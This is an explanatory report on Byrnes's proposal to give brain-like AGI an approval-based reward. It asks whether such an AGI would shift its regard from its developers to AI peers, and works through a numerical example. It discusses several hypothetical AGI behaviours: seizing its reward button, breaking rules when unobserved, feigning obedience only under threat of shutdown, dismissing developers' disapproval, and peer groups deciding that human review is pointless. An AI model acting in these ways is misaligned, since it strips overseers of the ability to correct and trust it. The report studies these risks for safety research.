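# Whether a brain-like AGI with approval-based reward would reorient from its developers to AI peers

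## What approval-based reward is and what reorientation would mean

Approval Reward is a hypothesised innate drive that makes a person feel good when someone who matters to them seems to feel good about them, and bad when that someone seems to feel bad about them. The name comes from Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the Astera Institute. AGI means AI that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Byrnes has considered whether programmers could build a similar drive into a future AGI that learns as the brain does, so that it would care what people think of it. Such an AGI might spend most of its time among other AIs. If their opinion also produced reward in it, it could come to care more about what they think than about what its developers think, much as many teenagers turn from their parents to their friends. Nobody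 can test this directly, because no AGI of this kind exists.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes sets out the idea at length in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). By "brain-like AGI" he means a hypothetical AGI that uses the brain's learning algorithms, which he takes to be a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. "Model-based" means that the system also builds a model of the world and uses it to predict where a plan would lead. "Actor-critic" means that one part of the system chooses what to do while another estimates how well it will turn out, and both learn from the reward. A function in the source code computes the reward, and programmers can write that function however they like. Byrnes thinks the choice of function is by far the most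 important way people could influence what the AGI ends up wanting.

He bases this picture on neuroscience. In *Two subsystems*, the third part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022, revised 2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. Among other things, it sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, the cortex runs broadly similar learning algorithms in squirrels and humans, and squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn to pursue status largely because their brainstems reward different things.

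Byrnes does not claim the division as his own, and says that others, including Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, have described it similarly. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises his synthesis of the literature, and its author proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specialised training signals into the brain. The broad division therefore has some support among researchers, but the social circuits that Byrnes places in the Steering Subsystem are much more conjectural.

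The division implies that someone could build an AGI by copying the Learning Subsystem and get intelligence without human kindness. Byrnes thinks an AGI would probably need some innate drives, such as curiosity, to learn at all, but not social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of these and are still intelligent. He therefore expects a brain-like AGI to have no Approval Reward unless its developers figure out how the human version works and deliberately write something like it into the reward function. The reorientation this report considers could happen only to an AGI whose developers had done that.

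### How the drive works

Byrnes gives the example of Bob, whose friends all think highly of wine. When Bob talks about wine over dinner, his friends warm to him, and noticing this is innately rewarding. As a result, he gravitates towards wine connoisseurship, even if he has no special taste for wine. The strength of the reward depends on whose approval it is, and Byrnes uses "friends and idols" as shorthand for the people whose approval counts most.

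In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), a later part of the series, Byrnes discusses the same motive under an older name, the drive to feel liked or admired. He gives three reasons to think it is innate, rather than something Bob learned because popularity is useful. Small children crave admiration even when they gain nothing else from it. Byrnes would be far more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that some obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. And people differ in how much they want admiration, as they differ in sensitivity to pain. These observations fit an innate drive, but they are informal, and a habit that children learn early and then over-apply would produce some of the same behaviour. Nobody has yet identified the neurons that Byrnes's theory requires.

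The theory also has to solve what Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark that implies you are stupid. Your understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in the Learning Subsystem that you acquired during your lifetime. Your genes cannot have wired that pattern to a reward circuit in advance, because they could not specify which neurons would store it. Byrnes proposes that when you think about another person's feeling, your brain briefly and involuntarily produces a faint version of it, which is why people wince when they see someone else punched in the stomach. A circuit in the brainstem or hypothalamus can detect the wince without any concept of Rita or of punches. If the circuit combines it with a few other signals, such as how much you like the person, it can issue the appropriate reward.

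Your impression of what someone else feels about you therefore triggers the reward, even if that impression is wrong. This part of the mechanism doesn't require the other party to be human, but whether an AI's opinion would have any effect depends on further conditions in Byrnes's theory.

Approval Reward is closely related to Sympathy Reward, but they differ in what the other person is thinking about. Your pleasure at a friend's delight is Sympathy Reward if she is delighted that her team won, and Approval Reward if she is delighted with you for getting her the ticket. Sympathy Reward makes people want others to feel good, while Approval Reward makes them want to be likeable and impressive, and to get credit for their help. Both drives reverse towards enemies, making it pleasant to see them suffer and fun to provoke them, but Byrnes thinks programmers can and should leave the reversed versions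 out of an AGI.

Byrnes argues that Approval Reward would produce different motivations from a reward button that the developer presses whenever the AGI behaves well. If the developer presses the button in secret, the AGI learns to want someone to notice it following the rules, which leaves it free to break them unobserved. If the AGI knows about the button, it learns to want button presses, and the surest way to get those is to seize the button. In both cases the reward depends on what the developer can see from outside, whereas Approval Reward depends partly on what the AGI is thinking, because it also arrives when the AGI merely imagines that someone is pleased with it.

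### Pride and self-image

Byrnes uses the reward for imagined approval to explain pride. Bob, alone in his kitchen with a good bottle, pictures how his friends would react if they could see him, and gets a weaker form of the reward that their real admiration would bring. This reward takes little effort and is always available. Byrnes guesses that many people turn their attention to imagined approval thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing.

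With enough repetition, the habit shapes how people see themselves. Thoughts about how they look from the outside come to feel good or bad depending on what their friends and idols would think. Someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will explain these same two desires differently depending on her friends. If they admire readers, she will regard reading as her real self and blame her walks on restlessness. If they admire walkers, she will tell herself that an addictive book kept her indoors.

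Pride can keep people to a norm when nobody is watching. Byrnes reports that when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, even if the person he is talking to would hardly mind. He takes this as a sign that he cares about being honest and not only about his reputation. People can even hold themselves to the standards of a cartoon character or Jesus.

It is less clear how long an AGI's pride would last without real approval. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes stages a debate on this between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist. The pessimist holds that pride needs occasional contact with people who might really approve of you or catch you out, and observes that people start behaving badly or irrationally in isolation and when they have unchecked power. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble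 through thirty years of great power, and that programmers might find some parameter that removes the need for contact. Byrnes concludes that pride can survive extreme imbalances of power, but only under the right setup. If the optimist is right, an AGI could keep a self-image that it formed around its developers even where they seldom speak to it. If the pessimist is right, its pride will in the long run follow whoever supplies the real approval, which in a workplace full of AIs would mostly be other AIs.

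Pride can also start from something a person already likes. Bob might love the taste of wine, come to admire others who love it, and then feel proud of being someone they would like. Byrnes calls this route "desire-first" and the route that starts with admired friends "person-first". Desire-first pride should change less when Bob's company changes, because he still likes wine and that liking even influences whom he admires.

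### Why Byrnes considers it

Byrnes assumes that researchers already have a brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with complete indifference to human welfare, and that other groups will have one within a year or two. He asks what reward function the researchers should write instead. Sympathy Reward alone would not be enough, because an AGI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward could push against this, because in humans it leads to pride in honesty and helpfulness and to respect for what other people actually want. Byrnes thinks some mixture of the two might make the AGI less ruthless in pursuing a goal.

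Byrnes describes his notes as "very very far short" of a proper plan, and says he expects even his favourite version to fail, though less badly than the alternatives he can think of. An AGI that craved admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. An AGI that learned from one person's approval might find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. Both worries are about how the AGI would pursue human approval. Reorientation would be a separate failure, in which the drive works much as its designers intended, but the AGI seeks approval from other AIs instead of its developers.

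### What could shift

Byrnes imagines training the AGI through ordinary conversation, in which a person gives it a problem, the AGI solves it, and the person says "great!" He would have the programmers choose whose approval counts, and he notes that parents of teenagers lack this advantage. Suppose the AGI then works among AI peers, meaning other AIs, whether copies of it or different models, that interact with it and evaluate what it does. An approval source is any person or AI whose apparent opinion gives the AGI Approval Reward.

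The developers would be few and slow compared with AI peers. Byrnes imagines AGIs that think about a problem 100 times faster than he does. Waiting an hour for a developer's reply would give such an AGI the equivalent of about four days of human thinking. If ten developers each gave 20 judgments a day and 100 AI peers each gave one a minute, the AGI would receive 200 judgments a day from humans and 144,000 from AIs. These figures are invented, but they show how lopsided the AGI's social experience could become without anyone intending it. The counts alone don't determine whose approval would matter more, since one word from an idol can outweigh a great many from strangers.

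Reorientation means a lasting shift in whose approval guides the AGI, from its developers to its AI peers. The word "guides" covers at least three things:

- whose company the AGI seeks when it has a choice;
- whose norms it adopts, including its sense of what good work and good conduct are;
- whose disapproval restrains it when it wants to do something and could.

One of these may shift without the others. An AGI might consult its peers all day because they answer at once, but still refuse to delete a log because its developers would be dismayed. Byrnes treats the desire to think about and interact with others as an innate drive separate from Approval Reward, so a change in company is weak evidence of a change in whose opinion the AGI cares about. The AGI might also keep seeking out its developers but adopt its peers' view that human review is a formality. Or it might adopt their way of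 laying out code, which need not be a problem.

The third item matters most for safety and is the hardest to observe. An AGI that had stopped caring what its developers thought might still obey them because it expected them to shut it down otherwise. It would behave like an AGI that still cared for as long as the developers were watching and could shut it down. Telling the two apart would require a case in which the developers' disapproval was the AGI's only reason to hold back.

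Nobody can run that test, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Theory can show what would follow if Byrnes's mechanism is right, and which of its settings would favour developers or peers. Studies of adolescents can show whether, and how far, people with the human drive shift in each of the three ways. Rearing studies of children and animals that grew up in unusual company can show how much early experience fixes whose company and opinion matter to them later. Experiments on language-model agents can show whether other AIs influence their behaviour, though these agents learned their social habits largely by imitating human text and have no Approval Reward in Byrnes's sense. Observing AI agents that already interact in large numbers can show what norms arise outside the laboratory, but seldom why an agent follows them.

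## What makes one evaluator's approval count more than another's

In Byrnes's theory, a person's approval counts to the extent that it triggers what he calls the compassion/spite circuit in your brain. This circuit produces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, along with their reversed versions for enemies. An AGI with a copy of the circuit would care what its AI peers thought only to the extent that they triggered it too.

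### How the circuit works

Byrnes described the circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It begins with conspecific detection, which means recognising another member of one's own species. The brainstem contains innate detectors for simple sensory patterns, such as a spider's skittering movement. These detectors make mistakes, so a harmless centipede can set off the spider detector and an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still may go undetected. Byrnes thinks that humans have similar detectors for faces, gaits, voices and touch that all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific".

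Detectors alone would respond to other people only when they are present. Byrnes uses short-term predictors, small learning circuits mostly in or near the amygdala, to explain why thoughts can trigger the same reactions. Each time the spider detector fires, for example, a predictor adjusts to respond to whatever the person was thinking about at that moment. Eventually the word "spider", or the thought of a certain corner of the basement, produces the same reaction, so people react even when they are only told that a spider is behind them. Another predictor does this for the conspecific signal, so thinking about an absent friend can switch it on.

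The predictors have to learn from the right thoughts. If you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor, a predictor that learned from the daydream would make you afraid of her. Byrnes thinks this doesn't happen because the spider involuntarily pulls your attention away from the daydream, and the predictor learns only while you are attending to what you see.

The conspecific signal affects attention differently, by making you stop attending to your own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that your cortex represents in that moment is therefore part of your idea of the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, your idea of Zoe brings up the idea of stress, which triggers a predictor that learned from your own stress. Because the conspecific signal is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat the stress as Zoe's.

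Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, but admits that the name may be too grand for what could be a simple learned association. It only works for feelings. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that, because it has innate signals for pleasure, pain and arousal but not for saxophones.

Your reaction to Zoe's pleasure depends on two more variables. The friend–enemy parameter makes her pleasure feel good if she is a friend and bad if she is an enemy. Your physiological arousal determines how strong that feeling is. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because more is at stake. Byrnes is referring to the brief jump in arousal when you recognise someone, not your general alertness.

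In simplified form, the reward from one encounter is:

reward = detection × friend–enemy × arousal × felt pleasure

Detection is 1 if the conspecific signal is on and 0 if it is off. Felt pleasure is negative if the other person seems displeased. Byrnes draws the circuit in diagrams and gives no such equation. The equation omits some of what he believes, such as that very high arousal can feel bad by itself, which people describe as being overwhelmed.

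The formula doesn't require the other person's pleasure to have anything to do with you, so Byrnes uses timing to get from compassion to approval. When Zoe makes eye contact with you, turns to face you, or walks up and says "hey", your detectors respond strongly just as she is thinking about you. The circuit is therefore most active when her feelings are likely to be about you, and you learn to want her to feel good about you in particular.

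### How far to trust the theory

Byrnes regards the theory's innate detectors and short-term predictors as rock-solid, and he feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism and the brief simulation of others' feelings. The compassion/spite circuit is much more speculative, and he calls his examples of specific social instincts "oversimplified at best". Arousal and the friend–enemy parameter, which determine whose approval counts most, belong to this speculative part.

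Nobody has yet identified the neurons for the conspecific signal or the friend–enemy parameter. Byrnes guesses that they are in the hypothalamus, and that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. To find the conspecific signal, he suggests locating a face detector in the brainstem and following its outgoing connections. The neural basis of arousal is better established, and he names the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons, as its main controller. The current version of his account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still a preprint.

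Animal experiments fit the theory but don't favour it over simpler ones. Byrnes cites Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. He concedes that his circuit isn't needed to explain this behaviour, because rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

The theory may also be too flexible to test. Byrnes developed it in *Social drives 1* (2025), where a reader commented that he seemed to add new parts as new cases came up, and suggested several psychological experiments. Byrnes acknowledged the danger of making up explanations after the fact, but doubted that such experiments would settle much, because he could easily explain either result.

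These doubts matter less for an AGI than for people. If programmers wrote the circuit into the AGI's reward function, it would work as written, whether or not human brains contain anything similar. But if Byrnes is wrong about humans, programmers would have less reason to expect the circuit to produce human-like pride and loyalty, or to use human adolescents as a guide to the AGI's behavior.

### Whether an AI peer would register as somebody

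An AI peer has no body and may have no face or voice. When it reviews the AGI's code, the AGI might see only a few lines of text, which are a poor match for detectors of faces and voices. Asterisk also describes the human steering subsystem as directing attention to faces and voices.

For an AGI, programmers would have to build the detectors. Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that they could use ordinary machine learning, and he is sure that adequate detectors of human speech already exist. His instinct is to tune the AGI to people only, excluding even the charismatic animals that human detectors seem to respond to. An AI peer that communicated in text would then not trigger the detectors. One that spoke in a synthetic human voice, or appeared on a screen with a human face, might trigger them by accident.

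AI peers' approval could also come to count through learned generalisation. An AGI that had learned about people partly through conversation would associate written praise and criticism with people, and AI peers produce plenty of both. Byrnes gives the similar human example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. His case shows that text from an AI can be enough to make some people want to help it, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

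Who counts as somebody can also change. Byrnes notes that a person who regards bees as automatons may start caring about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends and idols do. He gives a more speculative example from the ancient Near East, where people fed and dressed statues of gods and took them to visit other statues. He suggests that realistic images seemed alive to adults there until around 1300–800 BC, when they gradually stopped seeming so. If he is right, people with the same innate detectors reacted differently to the same objects depending on their culture. An AGI among AIs that treated one another as somebody might learn from them to do the same.

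It's unclear whether such a learned response would last. If the innate detectors registered no one present each time the AGI read a peer's message, and the predictor learned from that, the response would fade. If the predictor did not learn while the AGI was reading, the response could persist indefinitely. Byrnes doesn't discuss this case, but his theory allows both outcomes, since he supposes that predictors learn in some states of attention and not in others. Programmers would have to choose whether the predictor learns during reading, and might not realise that this affects whose approval the AGI wants.

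Detection can also fail because of how the observer thinks about the other party. Byrnes says that people sometimes view another person as an automaton rather than someone acting from felt desires, and that the conspecific signal then stays off. The AGI could easily view a program that runs a fixed checklist as an automaton, but it would find it harder to view a copy of itself that way.

### Whether the AGI would feel a peer's approval

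The circuit responds only to apparent feelings. If a peer reports that three tests have failed, the AGI experiences no disapproval unless it thinks the peer is displeased. Much routine feedback between AIs might therefore carry no social reward, even if it is useful.

When the AGI does attribute feelings to a peer, it might read them well. By default, people assume that others feel what they would feel in the same situation, and they correct this assumption when it leads to wrong predictions. The assumption works well between similar minds. If an elegant proof delights the AGI, it will probably delight a copy of the AGI too, whereas a developer may be tired or may not follow the proof. The AGI would therefore find its peers easier to please, just as people find it easier to buy presents for friends who share their taste.

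This advantage is smaller than it looks, because an AGI that mistakenly believed a developer was delighted would get just as much reward, at least until it discovered the mistake. Similarity makes a peer's approval easier to predict and obtain, but it doesn't make each approval stronger.

How much similarity helps would also depend on how programmers gave the AGI its concepts of emotion. Byrnes considers letting the AGI have human-like emotions and use them as a template for everyone else's, which other AIs of the same design would fit closely. He also considers letting the AGI form concepts of human emotion by watching people, then having programmers find and label those concepts. An AI peer's states might fit these labels poorly unless the peer expressed itself much as humans do. Byrnes currently leans towards labelling, though he sees unsolved problems with it. Labelling would make human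 approval somewhat easier for the circuit to register than AI approval.

The timing of contact with AI peers would favour Approval Reward over Sympathy Reward. A reviewer's message arrives just after the reviewer has been considering the AGI's work, so it works rather like eye contact. Byrnes imagines a woman named Phoebe who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably when someone looks at or speaks to her. He expects her desire for admiration to be much stronger than her compassion. An AGI that encountered its peers mainly as reviewers would be in a similar position, and might want to impress them without caring much how they were doing.

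### Stakes and friendship

Byrnes used to think that you want someone's approval in proportion to how much you like or admire them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he changes his mind and says it depends on how high-stakes the interaction feels, provided you don't see them as an enemy. He would react strongly to a boss's approval even if he only mildly liked the boss. Admiration still raises the stakes, because someone you admire can crush your self-esteem.

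Some of the arousal that people evoke is innate. Byrnes thinks tall people evoke it because they could beat you up. Much of it is learned, and depends on whether the person could change your life. His nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration, but "basically couldn't care less" about being idolised by a four-year-old the family saw regularly.

Routine feedback from AI peers would probably count for little, more like a four-year-old's admiration. If one of a thousand interchangeable reviewers dislikes a function name, the consequences for the AGI are small. The developers can retrain the AGI, shut it down or give it a better problem to work on, so their opinion should matter to it the way a boss's does.

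An AI peer's approval would evoke more arousal in the AGI if the peer had power, such as allocating computing time or deciding which of the AGI's plans go ahead. Developers who delegated such decisions to the peer would become somewhat less important to the AGI. The AGI would also learn from experience how much is at stake with each evaluator. If its developers always accepted its AI manager's recommendations, it might come to find conversations with them uneventful, even though they could still shut it down.

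Making the developers as intimidating as possible wouldn't help either. Byrnes thinks that many autistic people find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, and that this weakens their drive to be admired. An AGI with this kind of circuit could learn to avoid talking to developers if every conversation might end in retraining.

Byrnes says he is "a bit hazy" about how the brain sets the friend–enemy parameter. Part of his answer is that people become friends by being associated with good things, such as bringing you food when you are hungry. AI peers that quickly supplied missing data or fixed a broken tool would have many chances to become friends this way. Developers would also help the AGI, but they would sometimes have to refuse its requests or stop its work.

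He also thinks the parameter can flip within a second or two, depending on what you are thinking about. Genghis Khan can seem like an enemy when you think of the people he killed and like a friend when you think of his talent as a leader. Similarly, the AGI might regard a developer as a friend when it remembered her help and as an enemy when it remembered her veto. Programmers could prevent this by fixing the parameter at a positive value. The AGI would then have no enemies among its peers either, and the difference between developers and peers would depend only on detection, arousal and how pleased each seemed.

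### Why frequency is not itself a weight

The formula contains no term for how often someone evaluates you. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds tend to find 17-year-olds impressive and 40-year-olds embarrassing and irrelevant. They copy the 17-year-olds and ignore the 40-year-olds or make a show of defying them. Yet most 13-year-olds live with parents who are about 40 and spend their days with teachers. If the number of evaluations decided whose approval counted, they would copy their parents and teachers instead.

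This is an everyday observation, not a study, and 13-year-olds may have other reasons to copy people slightly older than they are. But it counts against any simple argument that an AGI would follow its peers because they judged it more often. It also suggests that developers couldn't keep the AGI's regard merely by spending more time with it.

Crowds seem to be an exception. The reader who commented on *Social drives 1* pointed out that compassion does not grow with the number of victims, while stage fright seems to grow with the size of the audience. Byrnes answered that victims of a distant earthquake are abstract, whereas a performer can make eye contact with one person after another, and each of them fully triggers the circuit. On this view, a single average score from 1,000 AI reviewers would have roughly the effect of one evaluation on the AGI, while separate messages from them would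 count as 1,000 evaluations.

### How frequency could matter anyway

Frequent contact with its peers would give the AGI more opportunities to learn about them. Each encounter can change how readily the AGI detects a peer as somebody, how much arousal the peer evokes and how friendly it seems. The AGI would also learn its peers' preferences in much more detail than its developers'. But this learning need not favour the peers. If 10,000 peer reviews had no consequences, the AGI might learn thoroughly that such reviews did not matter.

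The developers could keep their influence over the AGI even while absent. Byrnes holds that a desire persists as long as it keeps predicting reward, and that the brain unlearns it when the reward fails to come. An AGI that rarely saw its developers would seldom be rewarded for pleasing them, but it would also have few occasions to unlearn the desire. A developer who appeared occasionally and ignored good work might weaken that desire more than a long absence would.

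Peers could also offer an escape from disapproval. Disapproval from a friend is unpleasant, and people can relieve the unpleasantness by changing their behaviour or by making the disapproval stop registering. Byrnes lists five ways in which another person's suffering can fail to trigger Sympathy Reward, and essentially the same five apply to disapproval. An AGI that wanted to stop feeling its developers' disapproval could:

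- avoid thinking about them or reading their messages;
- think of them in a way that doesn't switch on the conspecific signal, for example as part of the machinery of oversight;
- come to see them as enemies;
- decide that they are unimportant;
- persuade itself that they are secretly pleased.

The AGI need not do any of this deliberately, since thoughts that bring relief are rewarding and become habits. Byrnes says that if his friends disapproved of his interests, he would probably stop mentioning those interests to them, and might eventually lose touch and find friends who thought the interests were cool. Finding new friends takes a person time, but an AGI that worked among thousands of AIs might find some that approved of almost anything.

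People do not always take this way out, and Byrnes finds that harder to explain than the cases where they do. He thinks people keep paying attention to a suffering friend partly because they take pride in being compassionate, and partly because anxiety keeps pulling their attention back. An AGI might likewise take pride in listening to criticism, or be unable to stop worrying about it. It would also have nothing to escape by turning to its peers unless its developers disapproved of something the peers accepted. If the two groups mostly agreed, peers could judge the AGI constantly without drawing it away from its developers.

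### Shared interests

The desire-first route gives AI peers an advantage even if they have no power over the AGI. Bob comes to admire other wine lovers because some of his excitement about wine attaches to them. Byrnes adds in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if Zoe frequently talks about something he finds inherently exciting, this should add to the arousal he associates with her. This effect depends on how often Zoe talks about the subject, not on how often she judges him.

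Byrnes would like an AGI that hates being confused and loves to understand things. Such an AGI might have far more to talk about with other AIs than with people. A peer could read its new proof in seconds and reply with a generalisation, while a developer might need a week to check the first lemma. The AGI could come to admire the peer because the conversation was so interesting. It could come to admire a developer for the same reason if she regularly brought it the most interesting problems.

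Byrnes thinks a second process, which he calls cross-talk, is also involved. He illustrates it with an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult watches, says he still doesn't care, and walks away, but the boy is delighted and thanks him. Byrnes first explained this as a mistaken belief that other people share your tastes. A highly intelligent AGI would soon correct that mistake, so he now suspects that excitement spills over from thoughts about the game to thoughts about the person watching, whatever you believe about them. He is still quite uncertain about the details.

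If Byrnes is right about cross-talk, the AGI would enjoy showing its work even to developers who only half understood it. Shared interests would raise its AI peers' standing, but the AGI would still value the developers as an audience. Byrnes even hopes to use the desire-first route as a safeguard.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers, not Byrnes's, to show how frequency and weight combine. Suppose the AGI regards everyone as a friend, so the friend–enemy parameter is always 1. Its daily reward from each group is then the number of evaluations that day multiplied by the chance that it detects the evaluator as somebody, by arousal, and by the average approval it feels from that group.

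| | Developers | AI peers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per day | 50 | 50,000 |
| Chance of detection | 1 | 0.1 |
| Arousal | 1 | 0.05 |
| Average felt approval | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward per day | 25 | 125 |

The AGI ignores nine out of ten AI evaluators and barely reacts to the rest, but still gets five times as much total reward from them as from its developers. This result depends on the assumed values. For the AI evaluators, detection times arousal is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If that product were 0.001, each group would supply 25 units of reward a day, and below that the developers would supply more. Nobody knows whether the product would be above or below 0.001 in a real AGI. When a reader asked Byrnes whether an AGI might dismiss human approval and value that of other AGIs, he replied that the answer would depend on a much more detailed design, in which programmers would have several parameters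 to set.

Peers have much less influence on a single disagreement than on the daily total. If a developer and a peer disapprove equally strongly, the developer's disapproval has a weight of 1 and the peer's has an average weight of 0.005, a ratio of 200 to 1. Even when the AGI detects the peer as somebody, the ratio is 20 to 1. Suppose the AGI is about to delete a log, one developer objects and 20 peers approve just as strongly. The peers' approval adds up to 0.1 and the developer's objection has a weight of 1, so the AGI leaves the log alone. It would take 200 approving peers to cancel out the objection. At 50,000 peer evaluations a day, the AGI receives 200 in about six minutes, but most of them will be about something else.

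Whether the daily total or the single disagreement matters more depends on what the AGI is learning. In a standard rule from reinforcement learning, the system keeps an estimate V of how rewarding something is, and after each reward r it moves the estimate a small step towards r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is a small number that sets the size of the step. With repeated updates, V approaches the average reward and stays near it. With the numbers above, the AGI would learn that a developer's evaluation is worth 0.5 on average and a peer's 0.0025. Having 1,000 times as many evaluations from peers would make the second estimate more reliable but not larger. The total reward does matter, however, when the AGI chooses how to spend its time. If it had to choose between a day with its developers and a day with its peers, it would compare total rewards of 25 and 125 and join its peers.

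The AGI could therefore prefer its peers' company and still let a developer's disapproval restrain it. Either group could shape its norms. Developers would comment on only 50 things a day, and on those their opinion would usually outweigh the peers'. On the many thousands of details they never mentioned, nothing would counter the peers' tiny rewards, which could slowly shape the AGI's idea of good work.

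Imagined approval changes the totals again, because the AGI can imagine anyone's reaction as often as it likes. If it imagines its developers' approval 1,000 times a day, and each instance is a tenth as rewarding as real approval, this adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 units of reward to the developers' 25. Imagining its peers' approval equally often would add only 0.25 to their 125. The developers' total would overtake the peers' at about 2,000 imagined reactions a day from each group. That rate is in line with Byrnes's guess about how often people imagine others' reactions, but the calculation assumes that imagined approval stays as rewarding when the AGI seldom meets the people it is imagining.

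## How AI agents that seek one another's approval could form their own norms

If the AI peers also have Approval Reward, each will adjust its behaviour to please the others, and what pleases them will change as they do so. The group could settle on norms that neither its developers nor any of its members chose. Groups of language-model agents have settled on shared conventions in experiments, and children sometimes develop their own culture.

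### From approval to norms

Byrnes regards norm-following as one of the main effects of Approval Reward. People want to live in a way that their friends and idols would think good and appropriate. This can mean being honest or ruthless, tidy or scruffy, devoted to analytic philosophy or to skateboarding, depending on who those friends and idols are. Byrnes thinks even people who pride themselves on defying convention are almost always following the norms of someone else they admire, such as a film character.

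He explains norm enforcement in much the same way. If Carol's friends admire honesty, she wants them to associate her with honesty. Telling the truth in front of them strengthens the association, and so does criticising a liar. Enforcement matters more than compliance in a population of AIs, because an agent that rejects others' work for breaking a norm puts pressure on agents that had no interest in it.

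A reader of Byrnes's account objected that Approval Reward could sustain the enforcement of norms but couldn't start it. Carol gains approval by criticising liars only if her friends take the criticism as a sign that she values honesty. They will do that only if they have already seen people punish what they dislike. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, neither Carol nor anyone else would expect approval for going first. Sympathy for victims could explain how people came to punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

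Byrnes replied with an account in two steps. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth as an enemy. Alice gets angry and may enjoy provoking or punishing her. This is only a clash over dinner, and no norm is involved yet. Everyone sees such clashes all the time and learns from them that people get angry at those who do things they dislike.

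Carol can then use what everyone has learned. She admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol mocks Ella for wearing skinny ones, Doris will infer that Carol loves baggy jeans too, and Carol finds that prospect rewarding. Byrnes thinks Carol might work herself up into real anger at Ella, or just act as an angry person would. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know more about how someone like Beth comes to count as an enemy.

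### Whether AIs would enforce norms

Alice's anger depends on the reversed rewards that Byrnes would leave out of an AGI. Without them, an AGI in Alice's position would still want pizza but would get no pleasure from Beth's discomfort, so enforcement could not start among such AGIs the way Byrnes describes.

This is weak protection, because an AGI that had read novels and watched videos of people would already know what it means to get angry at a rule-breaker. It could scold a peer to impress the others without any spite. Developers might also assign some agents to review others' work, in which case enforcement would exist from the first day.

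Byrnes is unsure whether an AGI can do without spite. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he worries that removing a major human emotion could damage the AGI's brief simulations of what other people feel. He considers keeping spite at a very low level, or only during part of training.

Simulations with simple learning agents show that enforcement can spread once agents have some reason to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved. Every agent could observe every punishment but otherwise learned separately. Social norms emerged, but the researchers had also built in a motivation to punish in line with the group, which the reader thought Approval Reward could not supply on its own.

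### Why the norms could be arbitrary

Approval Reward makes people enjoy some activities and hold some principles only because others do. Byrnes calls the results "semi-arbitrary" status games, and thinks nobody can predict what a group will end up caring about. If every agent in a group admires short explanations, an agent that writes a long one loses approval, so explanations stay short. A preference for long explanations would sustain itself in the same way, and which norm the group has may depend on what a few influential agents happened to do early on.

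A useless norm can even help a group learn useful ones. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put learning agents in a foraging game where some berries were poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. They did better when eating those berries was taboo and other agents punished it, because the punishment came sooner. When the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, agents learned to enforce and obey taboos faster and more stably, and they achieved better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. The result concerns simple agents in one game, but it means that a pointless rule need not disappear merely because obeying it is a burden.

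The social environment also has to matter enough for such norms to take hold. In *Dreamtime Social Games*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that our forager ancestors lived in bands of 20 to 50 people that could handle most individual risks, at least in good times. The other members of the band then mattered most to each person, and those who won status got more food, protection and mates. Hanson links this way of life to a strong human capacity for sincerely believing crazy and unhelpful things.

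AI agents that got their computing time and assignments through one another's recommendations would be in a similar position. They would have less freedom to set their own norms where results could prove them wrong. A group of agents could not go on for long accepting code that crashed every time. It could much more easily come to believe that a certain kind of human review was a waste of time, because skipping a review usually has no visible consequence.

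*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, gives a reason why approval would be especially influential when it is hard to learn from results. A farmer whose crop fails may not be able to tell whether his technique, the seed or the weather was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can frown at his technique while he is still planting. Approval is therefore a fast and easy way to learn, but it teaches good farming only if the neighbour wants him to succeed. Similarly, an AI agent that skipped a review would get a peer's approval long before anyone knew whether skipping it had been a mistake. That approval would be a poor guide if the peer mainly wanted tasks finished quickly.

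### Learning norms without a special drive

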